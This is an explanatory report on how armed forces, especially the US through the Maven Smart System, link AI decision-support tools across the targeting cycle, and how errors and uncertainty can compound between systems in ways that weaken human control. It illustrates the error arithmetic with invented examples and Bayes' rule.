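# Linked AI Decision-Support Systems in Military Targeting and Human Control

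## Targeting, decision-support systems and human control

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose whom or what to act against, select the means, carry out the attack and judge the result. Most of the work is collecting and checking information, and over the past decade armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of it. An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them.

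The amount of data was a large part of the motive for using AI. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than four million hours of video, according to Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. Analysts reviewed such video by eye and could process only 10 to 15 percent of it, Ekelhof (2018) reported in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, which draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

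Armed forces now also connect AI decision-support systems, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. People still approve attacks, but there is a dispute over whether they keep human control, meaning the ability to understand, judge and change or stop a decision to use force. That depends on who decides what in the targeting process, and when.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise targeting as a repeating cycle. The number of stages varies with doctrine, the official guidance on how a force operates. The 2021 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* has six stages.

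In the first phase, political leaders and senior commanders set the aims. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves target sets, which at this point are mostly broad categories such as air defence forces or military supplies. The task force commander then turns the political guidance into military objectives.

Staff first consider particular buildings, people and vehicles in the second phase, target development. Intelligence staff have to identify, locate and describe each candidate, and establish its function and its significance to the enemy. They check the quality of the intelligence before the case goes to a Target Validation Board, which is chaired by the task force commander or a delegate and includes operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board asks whether the target serves the objectives, whether the law permits an attack and whether the sources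 are credible. Targets that pass go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are limits on how or when they may be attacked. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as cultural or religious sites. The process is slow, and Ekelhof found that studying a single enemy system, such as an air defence network, can take many months. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

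In the third phase, specialists match targets to weapons or non-lethal means. Certified analysts also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm expected from a planned strike. NATO describes the method behind these estimates as an "aid" to the commander's judgement and rules out using it as a replacement. This phase produces a draft order of priority and a list of target nominations, which are proposals to consider a person or object for attack.

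In the fourth phase, the task force commander makes the central decision by approving the prioritised target list, which is a formal order to the air, land and other component commands to engage. In the fifth phase, those commands plan the missions, repeating much of the earlier analysis in more detail, and then carry them out. An officer who holds "target engagement authority" approves the engagement itself. Commanders can delegate this authority, depending on the type of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage. Someone must still cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected civilian harm is excessive.

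The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* makes the units that fly the missions responsible for the accuracy of the target information they use. It also calls for an item-by-item check of impact coordinates, elevations and fuse settings, but only when direct electronic transfer of the data is impossible or fails. This is a small, early example of a working data link replacing a human check, although the units remain responsible for accuracy either way.

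In the sixth phase, staff assess the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again. Their findings inform the next round. Ekelhof stresses that the phases overlap and run in both directions, so the order above is partly a simplification for teaching. Human control depends on the number of review points, the stages at which a person can question, change or reject what a system has produced. The cycle has many of them, and most come well before anyone releases a weapon.

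### Planned and time-sensitive strikes

How much of this process a strike goes through depends on the time available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule. In the US Air Force, this planning extends 72 to 96 hours ahead and excludes the current day's operations. Some deliberate targets have a fixed time of attack. Others are "on call". For example, a crew may watch a building that becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives.

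Dynamic targeting covers what turns up too late for that, usually within the current 24 hours. Staff go through the same steps in compressed form, and for an unexpected target they may have to develop, validate and prioritise it on the spot. (The Australian Defence Force used to call the two methods "planned" and "immediate", and changed the names in *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* to match its allies.)

The label "time-sensitive target" indicates priority, and such a target can go through either method. NATO commanders designate these targets in advance, within categories that the Council approves, and may accept a higher level of risk to hit them. NATO's sample planning table includes a loaded missile launcher within range of NATO forces, which is to be engaged immediately using any available asset. The same row specifies who may authorise the attack and what level of collateral damage is acceptable.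 People have therefore made much of the decision before the launcher appears. The staff on duty mainly have to establish whether what is on the screen fits the description, and for that they depend heavily on their sensors and software.

### Describing, predicting, prescribing

AI-DSS do different kinds of work, and researchers usually sort them into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses. One system can combine all of them.

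Descriptive uses of AI collect and organise sensor data. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017, began this way, using computer vision to find and label objects in drone video. Before Maven, according to Ekelhof, analysts spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet.

Systems used for prediction infer something nobody has observed, either a future event or a hidden fact about the present. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly analysed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored people. A high score marked someone as a suspected courier for a terrorist organisation. The scores informed drone strikes and other operations, though they were probably only one of several inputs.

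A prescriptive system proposes what to do, for example by nominating targets, ranking them or recommending a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps users choose a munition to destroy a given target. The company reportedly trained the chatbot on material including military doctrine and international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict.

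People's chance of catching a software error depends on how the software is used. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point at a 2023 summit session summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). When software detects objects in satellite images, the result still passes through people who can spot errors. When it selects actions, people have much less opportunity to do so. I expect the difference is one of degree, since a wrong label can also go unnoticed.

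A second distinction is how the software produces its output. Armed forces have used rule-based tools for decades. A programmer writes the rule, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input always yields the same output. Machine-learning tools extract statistical patterns from large sets of examples. A trained model may be as repeatable as a formula, but no person wrote the rule it applies, and often no person can state it. If a rule-based tool gives a wrong range, an engineer can look for a bad formula or a bad fuel reading, but there may be no comparable fault to look for when a model mistakes a farm vehicle for a missile launcher.

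Machine learning also depends on the present resembling the past. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation mandated to protect people in armed conflict, raises this problem in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Opponents in a war change their behaviour and try to deceive, so a system's training data can lose their value soon after fighting begins.

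### How AI-DSS differ from autonomous weapon systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Diplomats have debated these weapons for years, but AI-DSS have only recently drawn similar attention.

Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) across a simplified targeting cycle of four phases. Autonomous weapons operate only while a force is carrying out a mission, whereas AI-DSS can be used before, during and after it to nominate and rank targets, track them, and assess damage. Using AI-DSS to set the overall aims of a campaign is so far more an aspiration than a practice.

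Errors also lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore focus on ways to intervene and on limits that people set beforehand, such as the types of target or the area of operation. For AI-DSS, the main issue is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

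The same system can fall on either side of the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons, depending on how it is used. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the same hardware engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun add that an AI-DSS becomes an autonomous weapon in effect if its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. Whether software only "supports" a decision therefore depends partly on the people and procedures around it, so its label in a manual is not enough to classify it.

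### Approving a strike and controlling the process

Writers now also apply terms from debates about autonomous weapons to AI-DSS. Bode (2025) sets out these terms in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. With a human "in the loop", the operator has to authorise the use of force, either by considering specific targets or by choosing from a list. With a human "on the loop", the system can detect targets and fire on them while the operator supervises, and the operator may have only a short time to veto. "Off the loop" means the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight.

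All these terms describe the end of the process. Bode objects that a person placed there may provide only the appearance of control, and that focusing on the final step draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing and processing data. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an officer receives one proposed target with a map, a collateral damage estimate and a recommended weapon. She can refuse the strike, but she cannot easily notice that a filter removed a report of families sheltering next door, or that the system ranked a safer alternative too low for anyone to forward it. She is in the loop by any definition, but earlier steps have already settled much of what she is deciding about.

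Ekelhof reached a similar conclusion by studying targeting practice. People and technologies form a long chain in which a decision at one link almost certainly limits the decisions at others. Software that determines what data people see can therefore matter at least as much as software in a weapon. A long chain also has many places for checks. Human control over the process means that people can use those checks effectively, which requires more than letting the last person refuse approval.

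A person's decision space at any one link consists of the options, information and time available when making a choice. Each of these can shrink separately, so a commander may have three hours but only one option. At the session Woodcock summarised, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska observed that people will interact with the same system quite differently depending on whether they have one hour, three or five. Operators of some air defence systems have seconds, which Bode considers too little time for any critical assessment of a target.

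### The claim that linking compounds the loss of control

The problem described so far could arise with a single system and a single user. The claim about linked systems goes further and has two parts, which writers often fail to distinguish.

In 2025, the ICRC warned the UN that when several AI decision-support systems draw on earlier decisions and feed into later ones, "an error in one system can compound or cascade errors" throughout planning and decision-making. The ICRC says this can happen "in some cases", but does not say how often.

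Bode points out that military personnel may have to control several platforms at once, and that these platforms may be networked with each other and draw on the outputs of AI-DSS that are themselves networked. Her example is the US Army's Project Convergence, a series of experiments in which people, robots and AI work together. Bode treats agency as something that people and machines come to share. If one person working with one machine already tends to defer to it, many such interactions risk reducing the room for human agency across the process. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term "kill webs" for the resulting networks of sensors, data and software that people have to navigate to reach a decision.

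Either part could be true without the other. Linked systems might be accurate at every stage and still leave their users with nothing real to decide. A commander with ample time and several options might still approve a strike on the wrong building because an early mislabelling had passed into every later product. The two parts also need different evidence. To test for error, researchers would compare the mistakes at the end of a linked process with those the same systems make when people use them separately. To test for human influence, they would look at what reviewers saw at each review point and how often those reviewers changed or rejected it.

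"Compounds" is also a stronger word than "causes". It implies that the systems reduce human control more when linked than they would unlinked, so an experiment in which one operator trusts one screen too readily only partly supports the claim. The opposing claim is that linked systems can strengthen human control by giving people more and better information than they would otherwise have.

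## How targeting systems are connected and what passes between them

Armed forces link their targeting systems mainly because the information for a single strike tends to be stored in many places. Around 2001, US staff kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew connections between people in PowerPoint, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In 2011, US forces in Afghanistan began using a data platform from the software company Palantir, and the combined data showed they had raided one location at least 20 times.

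Many drones, radars and satellites also used incompatible data formats, which added to the problem. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes analysts who worked from printouts collected at separate terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated from memory that people spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it.

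There were too few analysts for satellite images as well as drone video. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

The services and commands have trouble keeping each other up to date. Secrecy rules and poor communications often force air planners at different headquarters to keep separate copies of a target list. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that if one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list, another working from an old copy may still attack it. This is a good humanitarian argument for linking systems, whether or not they contain AI.

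### Three ways to join systems

Staff have traditionally moved information between the tools themselves. Air planners have recently done most of their target-list work in spreadsheets and slides, and at practically every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco visited or spoke with, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system. Staff who copy an entry from one tool to another can mistype it or use an old version. They also read the entry, so each transfer is also an informal check, although nobody designed it as one and a tired officer may skip it.

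With automatic data exchange, the tools remain separate but people no longer have to move data between them. The US Army and Marine Corps control artillery with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which can receive target assignments and fire orders directly from Maven. Such exchanges need an agreed message format, which limits what a message can contain. The air tasking order, which sets out all of a day's air missions, has a rigid structure designed for machines to read and little space for free text, so a planner's reservations about a target would not easily fit into it.

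A single platform can also merge several functions. Detections, maps, target lists and strike options then share one interface and one store of data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems, and that they could now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one. (By September the Pentagon's count of replaced systems was "six, eight, ten", according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.)

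Most headquarters mix these arrangements. Maven merges functions internally, exchanges data with AFATDS, and can export spreadsheets for offices that have no connection. One strike may involve all three, so finding out whether anyone checks the data requires looking at each handover separately.

### One target from sensor to strike

The most detailed public account of the data path comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters that helped develop Maven. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer there, described the process as of mid-2023 in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Suppose a satellite photographs a towed howitzer beside a farm.

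A computer-vision model searches the image for objects it has learned to recognise, such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. For each object it finds, it typically produces a label, a location and a confidence score, which measures how strongly the data match a category. This score may not equal the probability that the label is correct. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such models can misclassify objects with high confidence. Detection models commonly score several categories but pass on only the best match, and only if it meets a set threshold. The label may therefore read only "artillery" even if "farm machinery" scored almost as high.

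Once the model has processed an image, its detections appear in Maven in real time, without a person reviewing them first. The whole staff can see them, including the image analysts and the field artillery intelligence officer. Little information has been permanently lost at this point because analysts can still examine the image, but they have to choose to do so.

Next, software combines the detection with other data, such as an intercepted radio signal and drone video from the day before, into one estimate or picture. Engineers call this data fusion. An overlay shows the sources together on a map, so a viewer can see that the radio signal came from 300 metres away from the detection. A calculated estimate gives one position and one identity, and the record may no longer show the 300-metre disagreement. CSIS mostly describes an overlay, in which users move easily between types of sensor.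 Chabrier-Montijo writes of algorithms that fuse data from several sensors into a prioritised assessment, which sounds more like a calculated estimate. Neither account explains how the software weighs its sources, so the possible loss of the disagreement is an inference from how fusion generally works.

People then decide whether the object is a target. Analysts and the intelligence officer check it against three documents that the commander has already approved. A high-payoff target list sets out what is most worth attacking, target selection standards define how good a report must be, and an attack guidance matrix covers how and when to attack each type of target. Analysts also accept or reject the model's detections, and their verdicts help developers improve the model. Each verdict is only a yes or a no, so it does not show how certain the analyst was unless the analyst adds a note and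 the note is passed on with the record. Rejected detections presumably go no further, in which case the commander never learns how many there were.

Accepted detections go to Target Workbench, a tool within Maven, where they are prioritized before nomination. Chabrier-Montijo does not explain whether a person or the software sets the order. The record now has a type, coordinates and a rank. If the howitzer is ranked eleventh, the rank alone does not show whether it nearly came third or whether the ranking was based on an old report.

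Weapon pairing adds data about friendly forces. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank the candidates, but only from the data it has. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, only specially qualified crews may use a particular cruise missile. Software may find two suitable F-35s and two available pilots but have no record of the pilots' qualifications, so someone has to ask the squadron. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets and plan the missions, and they think this work still requires experienced people.

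The collateral damage estimate depends on what the target is, where it is and which weapon will hit it, so it builds on nearly every earlier output. The analyst who prepares it may not pass on the assumptions behind it, such as who is likely to be in the farmhouse at that hour. CSIS notes that Maven puts information about civilian populations in the same interface as the targets, but does not describe an automatic connection between that information and the estimate.

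Maven sends the strike request through the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that it also adjusts what people see to their role and security clearance. This protects secrets and keeps screens manageable, but the officer approving the strike may not see everything the analyst saw. Once a person has approved the strike, Maven sends the target information and fire order to the artillery unit through AFATDS. The gun crew needs coordinates and ammunition instructions, and probably never receives the satellite image.

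Staff can also publish the target as a track, a standard data-link message about an object and its position. The corps used both routes in a January 2023 exercise. It sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. It also published a track through an air operations centre for a B-52, which dropped live bombs in North Carolina.

After the strike, users watch the effects on surveillance feeds, and Maven can store the damage assessments. By the time those assessments inform the next round of targeting, the original doubt about the howitzer may be several records back. To recover it, users need the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from and what people or software did to it.

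### The Maven Smart System

The name "Maven" can refer to Project Maven, the wider Pentagon program that includes the detection algorithms, or to the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays those detections alongside other data and lets users act on them. Google worked on the project early on but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. The US government owns the platform and Palantir develops it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

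Detection algorithms can feed into a strike with or without the full platform. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's algorithms picked out a vehicle that US personnel had missed. A ground commander then called in an attack on it, which a survivor says hit civilians (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). A person therefore made a decision between the detection and the strike, but that does not show how much the person could see or check.

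The platform takes in drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports, maps and much else. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Palantir's own documentation lists six basic capabilities:

- management of the "battlespace", a live picture of the area of operations
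- target management
- AI-enabled planning and execution of deliberate operations
- computer-vision detections
- machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff share intelligence with foreign partners
- generative AI

Even within one platform, the outputs come from many suppliers. Probasco counted at least 21 companies that had helped develop the corps's version, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. ECS Federal, a contractor, added and dropped companies based on feedback from soldiers and the program. Users can also choose which algorithms to apply, so two analysts could see different detections in the same image without either making a mistake.

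Close contact between soldiers and developers has helped improve algorithms. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed one performing worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. They could notice this only because they saw enough of its results and knew enough about what those results should look like. A commander who receives only the final ranked list would find such a problem harder to notice.

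### What language models have added

Large language models let users question the platform and work with its contents in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

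Palantir's Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on top of language models without writing code. In March 2026 the company published examples in which Maven took in detections from another firm's AI system and passed them to a language-model agent for questions and analysis. In one, an agent used detections from drone sensors to recommend what to do next.

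These examples matter for human control because two AI systems run in sequence before a person reads the result. As Palantir presents it, the agent works on the detections, so if it relies on them alone, it cannot detect that the "howitzer" in the photograph is a farm machine. A user can still open the photograph. This part of CSIS's account relies on the company's own publications, which show that the connection is possible but not how often units use it in operations.

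The disclosure tool connects Maven to allies. It processes requests to share intelligence, automatically distributes what staff may release, and includes a policy library that runs on a language model. Software therefore has some influence over which US intelligence an ally receives, and the ally would not necessarily know what was missing.

It is harder to establish which language models Maven now uses. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks and originally powered these functions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That March a Marine Corps official told Janes, a defence publisher, that the service would not use Claude in Maven. The Pentagon then made agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others,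 listed in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the designation in August. Even so, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. A replacement model may summarise the same detections differently, even if nothing else on the screen changes.

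The evidence is stronger for some of Maven's connections than for others. The table separates connections that users or researchers have described, those that companies have demonstrated, and those that others have only proposed.

| Connection | What carries the data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection models to Maven's shared display | Software | Documented by the Field Artillery Association |
| Shared display to target list | Staff, after vetting | Documented by the Field Artillery Association |
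| Maven to the artillery system AFATDS | Software, after human approval | Documented by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| Maven to aircraft through a data link | A published track | Documented for a 2023 exercise by the Field Artillery Association |
| Outside AI detections to Maven's language-model agents | Software | Company examples, described by CSIS |
| Maven to the collateral damage estimate | Unclear | Inferred |
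| AI decision support to Tomahawk missile planning and air tasking systems | Software, if built | Proposed by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |

### Maven in late 2026

Maven has spread quickly. A 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026, every combatant command used it (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The official attributed the growth partly to the war with Iran, in which US forces used Maven to help select and strike targets.

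In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its units, including the reserves, on every applicable network. Previously only certain units could use it, and only on one secret network. Terrill also reports that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and that the Marines now file situation reports through an application within it. Many of the 100,000 users may therefore have little to do with choosing targets. But the situation reports also give the platform more information about friendly forces, which weapon pairing requires.

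In February 2026 the U.S. Army ran a week of courses for instructors, who were then to develop standard eight-hour training for Maven operators. The official in charge of the plan said in the Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that Maven was reaching units so fast that training had to follow as quickly as possible.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March that Maven become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. This status gives a system a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had previously managed its text functions while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced its computer-vision models.

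### Joint command and control, NATO and Ukraine

Maven is part of a larger US plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services and with allies. The Pentagon has pursued versions of the plan since 2019 and describes it as a set of connected capabilities, not one system. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a second battle management platform.

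What exists falls well short of the plan. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress. CSIS notes that the auditors also found duplicated efforts, restrictive data rules and limited awareness of lessons from earlier experiments.

Older systems are also an obstacle. XVIII Airborne Corps could connect Maven to the military's existing system for coordinating strikes between services, but does not use that system because it cannot handle the larger flow of data. The Air Force has used the same core software to build its air tasking orders for decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found several newer Air Force tools around it, some with AI, but none that manages the whole process. So people still do much of the work of connecting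 these tools in air planning, even though Maven has merged many of the same functions for artillery.

NATO members took part in one of the corps's Maven exercises in 2023, with access limited by role and clearance. In March 2025 NATO bought its own version for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Having the same supplier should make it easier to exchange target records between the US and NATO versions, but it does not prove that records pass between them automatically.

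Ukraine's best-known battlefield software, Delta, gives units a shared digital map of the fighting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in the same broad category as Maven and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, as software that gathers and sifts intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting. This is evidence that Delta merges data, but it doesn't show whether an enemy position marked in Delta reaches a gun crew by an automatic message or because a soldier reads out the coordinates.

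## How errors grow when one system's output becomes another's input

Coordinates sent to a gun crew or a program do not show how clear the original photograph was. An error cascade is an error in one system that causes or enlarges errors in the systems that use its output. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, describe how a slightly wrong recommendation from one algorithm distorts the work of the next, until after several layers nobody can easily verify the result or find where the mistake began.

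Errors can grow in four ways. A later system may treat a mistake as fact and build on it. A score may be reduced to a yes or no, which hides the uncertainty. Two systems may agree only because they share a source or a flaw. An output may return to the systems later as training data or intelligence. Under other conditions the same links reduce error, and simple arithmetic helps to distinguish these cases.

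### Errors carried down a chain

The easiest errors to follow are those with a size, such as a mistake about location. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives a ceiling for how large such an error can become. After stage k of a chain, the error e_k satisfies

e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k × e_(k−1)

Here ε_k is the largest error that stage k adds by itself, and L_k is the largest factor by which it can multiply an error it receives. Suppose three programs process a target's position in turn, and each adds at most 10 metres of error. The final error is then at most 30 metres if L is 1 at every stage, 70 metres if L is 2, and 17.5 metres if L is one half.

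So a longer chain does not always mean a much larger error. A stage that compares the position with a fresh image may remove part of the error it receives. A collateral damage estimate can magnify the error, because a shift of 20 metres may move the expected impact from an empty field to a farmhouse. The formula gives only an upper limit, and real errors may partly cancel. It also suits distances better than categories, because mistaking a harvester for a howitzer is not an error that can be measured in metres.

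Some errors are in the data before the first system processes it. Early in the Iraq War, the GPS coordinates that US forces often used to locate targets were accurate only to within 100 metres, according to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report by Arthur Holland Michel. A more accurate missile would not have corrected errors in the coordinates.

Classification errors are harder to express in a formula, but researchers have measured them in civilian software. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) tested a three-stage classifier in which the first stage filters messages and the later stages classify the rest. The full chain correctly classified 72 percent of 1,321 messages. About a fifth of its errors began at the first filter, and no improvement to the later stages could have corrected them. Later stages in a military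 system likewise cannot correct the error when a detection model overlooks a missile launcher or a filter drops a report of civilians.

The other four-fifths of the errors arose later in the chain. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a pipeline that judges points from peer reviews of scientific papers. On one path through it, the later step had an error rate of 31 percent after clean input and 47 percent after flawed input. But flawed input was rare, so it accounted for only about 16 percent of the later step's errors, and most arose in the step itself.

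Researchers can measure how much errors from earlier stages reduce a pipeline's performance by running it twice, once with correct answers from those stages and once with the pipeline's own answers. *PCFBench* (2026), a test of AI models on the design of optical components, includes this comparison. The language model GPT-4o-mini completed 38 percent of the tasks when given correct earlier answers and 21.5 percent when it used its own. The drop is large, but GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model that failed most tasks even with correct input. A similar comparison for a targeting system would need a set of cases where the truth is known, which is hard to obtain in a war.

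Whether a system recovers from an error also depends on the type of error. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted one fault at the start of a chain of calculations and had Anthropic's Claude models work through the rest. When a software tool visibly failed, Claude did the calculation itself and always recovered. When the fault was a false value among its working material, the main model tested never recovered, and running the step again reproduced the mistake. For faults that are hard to notice, the average number of corrupted later steps rose from 0.9 in a three-step chain to 4.7 in a seven-step chain. Chen and colleagues call this growth partly structural, because each calculation needs the previous answer.

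The exact numbers are therefore of little use for targeting, but the difference between visible and hidden faults probably does carry over. Staff and software can look for another source if a video link goes dead, but if a system labels a harvester "artillery", nothing in the message gives them a reason to check it.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that chains can also reduce errors. They ran 500 chains of two or three language models on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported or contradictory claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also dropped slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models removed or altered some correct material. The results also call for caution because a language model did part of the scoring.

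This design made correction easier because each model received the original question along with all the earlier answers, and each already had some knowledge of photosynthesis. A model that summarises Maven's detections has no such knowledge of what is in a particular field unless it can examine the image. A later stage can correct an earlier one if it has something to compare the answer with.

### Doubt lost when a score becomes a label

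An invented example with simple figures illustrates the remaining processes. Sensors observe 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. System A flags 90 percent of the valid targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects.

A therefore produces 90 true flags and 495 false ones, so only 15 percent of its flags are right, even though it classifies about 95 percent of all objects correctly. Because there are 99 harmless objects for every valid target, A's small error rate on harmless objects produces more flags than its high success rate on targets.

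Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. In its odds form it reads

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. For a flag from A, that is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18. The odds that an object is a valid target are 1 to 99 before the flag and 18 to 99 after it, which is again a probability of 15 percent.

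Now suppose that A flags some objects with a strong score and others with a weak one. The strong group contains 60 valid targets and 99 other objects, so 38 percent of strong flags are right. The weak group contains 30 valid targets and 396 other objects, so 7 percent are right. If A sends only the word "flagged", the next system has to treat all 585 objects as having the same 15 percent chance of being valid targets. That is about twice the correct figure for the weak flags, and the system cannot pick out the strong ones later because it never received the scores.

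Sending the score along with the label would help, but only if the recipient can interpret it correctly. In a test where half the objects were valid targets, 95 percent of A's flags would be right, and an engineer could honestly report "95 percent confidence." On the invented battlefield, only 15 percent of A's flags are right, although A works the same way as in the test.

Systems can also perform worse in real use than in tests. The ICRC's report cites a US Air Force targeting algorithm that seemed to succeed 90 percent of the time, when the true figure was nearer 25 percent. Holland Michel uses the case to show that even small differences in how people collect data can cause errors. He adds that there is no generally accepted standard for describing uncertainty to the person who has to deal with it. Uncertainty about an object's position and uncertainty about its speed need different measures,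 and combining several kinds in one number makes the total harder to interpret.

Language models can lose information in a similar way when they summarise. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked current models to list every shape in crowded artificial images and state how many there were of each kind. For one image, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes correctly, but the totals in the same response added up to 188. GPT-6.1 produced a perfect list for 20 of 50 images, but gave wrong counts for 19 of those 20. An officer who read only the summary would have had less accurate information than the list contained. Counting the entries with ordinary code removed most of these errors, but helped little on aerial images, where the lists themselves missed objects.

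### When two systems agree

Suppose system B now checks the objects A has flagged, and the software keeps only those that both systems flag. B has the same error rates as A, and its errors are independent of A's. The software keeps 81 of the 90 true flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77 percent of the remaining flags are correct.

Under Bayes' rule, B's agreement multiplies the odds by 18 a second time, which gives 324 to 99. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the systems' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that B is no more likely to flag a valid target if A has flagged it, and likewise for an object that is not a valid target. Two systems can meet this condition and still agree often, because both tend to flag valid targets and not flag other objects.

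Suppose instead that B uses A's data and repeats 60 percent of A's false flags. B still keeps 81 true flags, but it also keeps 297 false ones, so only 21 percent of the flags it keeps are right. Once A has flagged an object, B's agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (0.90 divided by 0.60).

| Invented example | True flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A alone | 90 | 495 | 15 percent |
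| A and B, independent errors | 81 | about 25 | 77 percent |
| A and B, shared data | 81 | 297 | 21 percent |

The link is very useful when the two systems' errors are independent. It removes about 470 false flags before anyone has to review them, though it also removes nine valid targets. With shared data, it still removes some false flags, but an officer who assumes the errors are independent would believe that 77 percent of the remaining flags are right when the true figure is 21 percent. The two cases may look identical on the screen, because both show two systems flagging the same object.

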